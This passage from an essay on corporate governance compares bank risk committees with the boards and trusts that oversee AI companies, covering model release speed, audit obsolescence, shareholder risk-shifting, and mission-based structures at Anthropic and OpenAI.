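The leading developers released major models roughly every 110 days, according to a 2024 estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. A bank's risk committee has to meet at least once a quarter, or about every 91 days. If an AI company releases a model two weeks after getting its final test results, a committee on a quarterly schedule has about a 15% chance (14 divided by 91) of meeting in between. The committee can call a special meeting, but someone first has to tell it that the results deserve one. Employees may also be using the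 model long before its release.

This makes late discovery more likely than at banks and makes reports go out of date sooner. Gomez and colleagues find that some audits go out of date faster than others. An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but new ways of getting around the model's safeguards can quickly make the results obsolete. An audit of who may approve a release, or of how employees report concerns, stays useful for longer. Outside directors who meet a few times a year are therefore better suited to setting release rules in advance than to judging each model, for which they need full-time staff or evaluators.

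The need to act quickly also strengthens the prediction that access without power will do little. A bank can reverse many bad positions over several weeks, at a cost. An AI company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works) once it has published them, so a warning that arrives after the release may be too late.

### AI companies may cause harm that shareholders do not bear

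Risk-shifting could be a much larger problem at an AI company than at a bank, because the AI company could cause damage many times its own value. Suppose a company is worth 100 and a new model would add 5 to its value, but has a 1% chance of causing damage of 1,000. If that happens, the company pays the victims everything it has, and the victims bear the other 900.

| | Average gain or loss |
| --- | --- |
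| Shareholders: (99% × 5) − (1% × 100) | +3.95 |
| Everyone else: 1% × 900 | −9 |
| Total | −5.05 |

Directors who served only the shareholders would approve the model. They would reject it only if the company were worth more than 495, because the shareholders would then have enough to lose. Some AI companies are now extremely valuable, which should make their shareholders more careful about risks of this size. They would still not be careful enough about a catastrophe whose harm far exceeded the company's value.

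This difference strengthens the prediction that overseers' loyalties matter more than their independence. The bank statistics gave that prediction little support, but the losses banks imposed on the public were small compared with the worst harms that AI researchers worry about, and capital rules and deposit insurance premiums made banks bear part of the cost. The difference also makes experts more dangerous if they serve only shareholders, since they may be better at finding profitable risks that would harm outsiders.

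### Some AI overseers have a public mission

Bank directors generally had to defend caution as good for the bank, but Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors can defend it as good for the public, even if it costs shareholders money. The prediction about loyalties therefore gives less reason for pessimism, since two companies have already changed whom their most powerful overseers serve.

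Defenders of these structures think the change is valuable. Morley and colleagues describe the trust as a modest experiment that lets Anthropic seek profits while committing it to safety. They note that the shareholder majority needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent grows over time. Opponents of OpenAI's earlier restructuring plan argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the nonprofit's control was what protected its mission. The main alternative, an ordinary nonprofit, could hardly pay for frontier AI because, as Lawfare notes, it cannot offer investors equity.

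Skeptics doubt that a mission is enough if nobody can measure or enforce it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. A trustee's neglect of the public may never show up in a number as clearly as a bank director's neglect of profits eventually shows up in the accounts. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

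Enforcement is also lopsided. The company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement, but the public cannot. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that such stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but would presumably not sue trustees who allowed unsafe and profitable decisions. At OpenAI, the state attorneys general provide at least some outside enforcement.

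Outsiders also cannot judge how secure the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation letting other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The designers may have struck a sensible balance, but nobody can confirm that without seeing the agreement.

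A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes that courts fill part of the gap by examining how directors make decisions with large social consequences, much as courts already examine how a board decides to sell a company. Companies would audit their own compliance and report the results to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act. This would give directors a stronger reason to take a public mission seriously, but courts would judge how directors reached a decision, not how much risk the company took.
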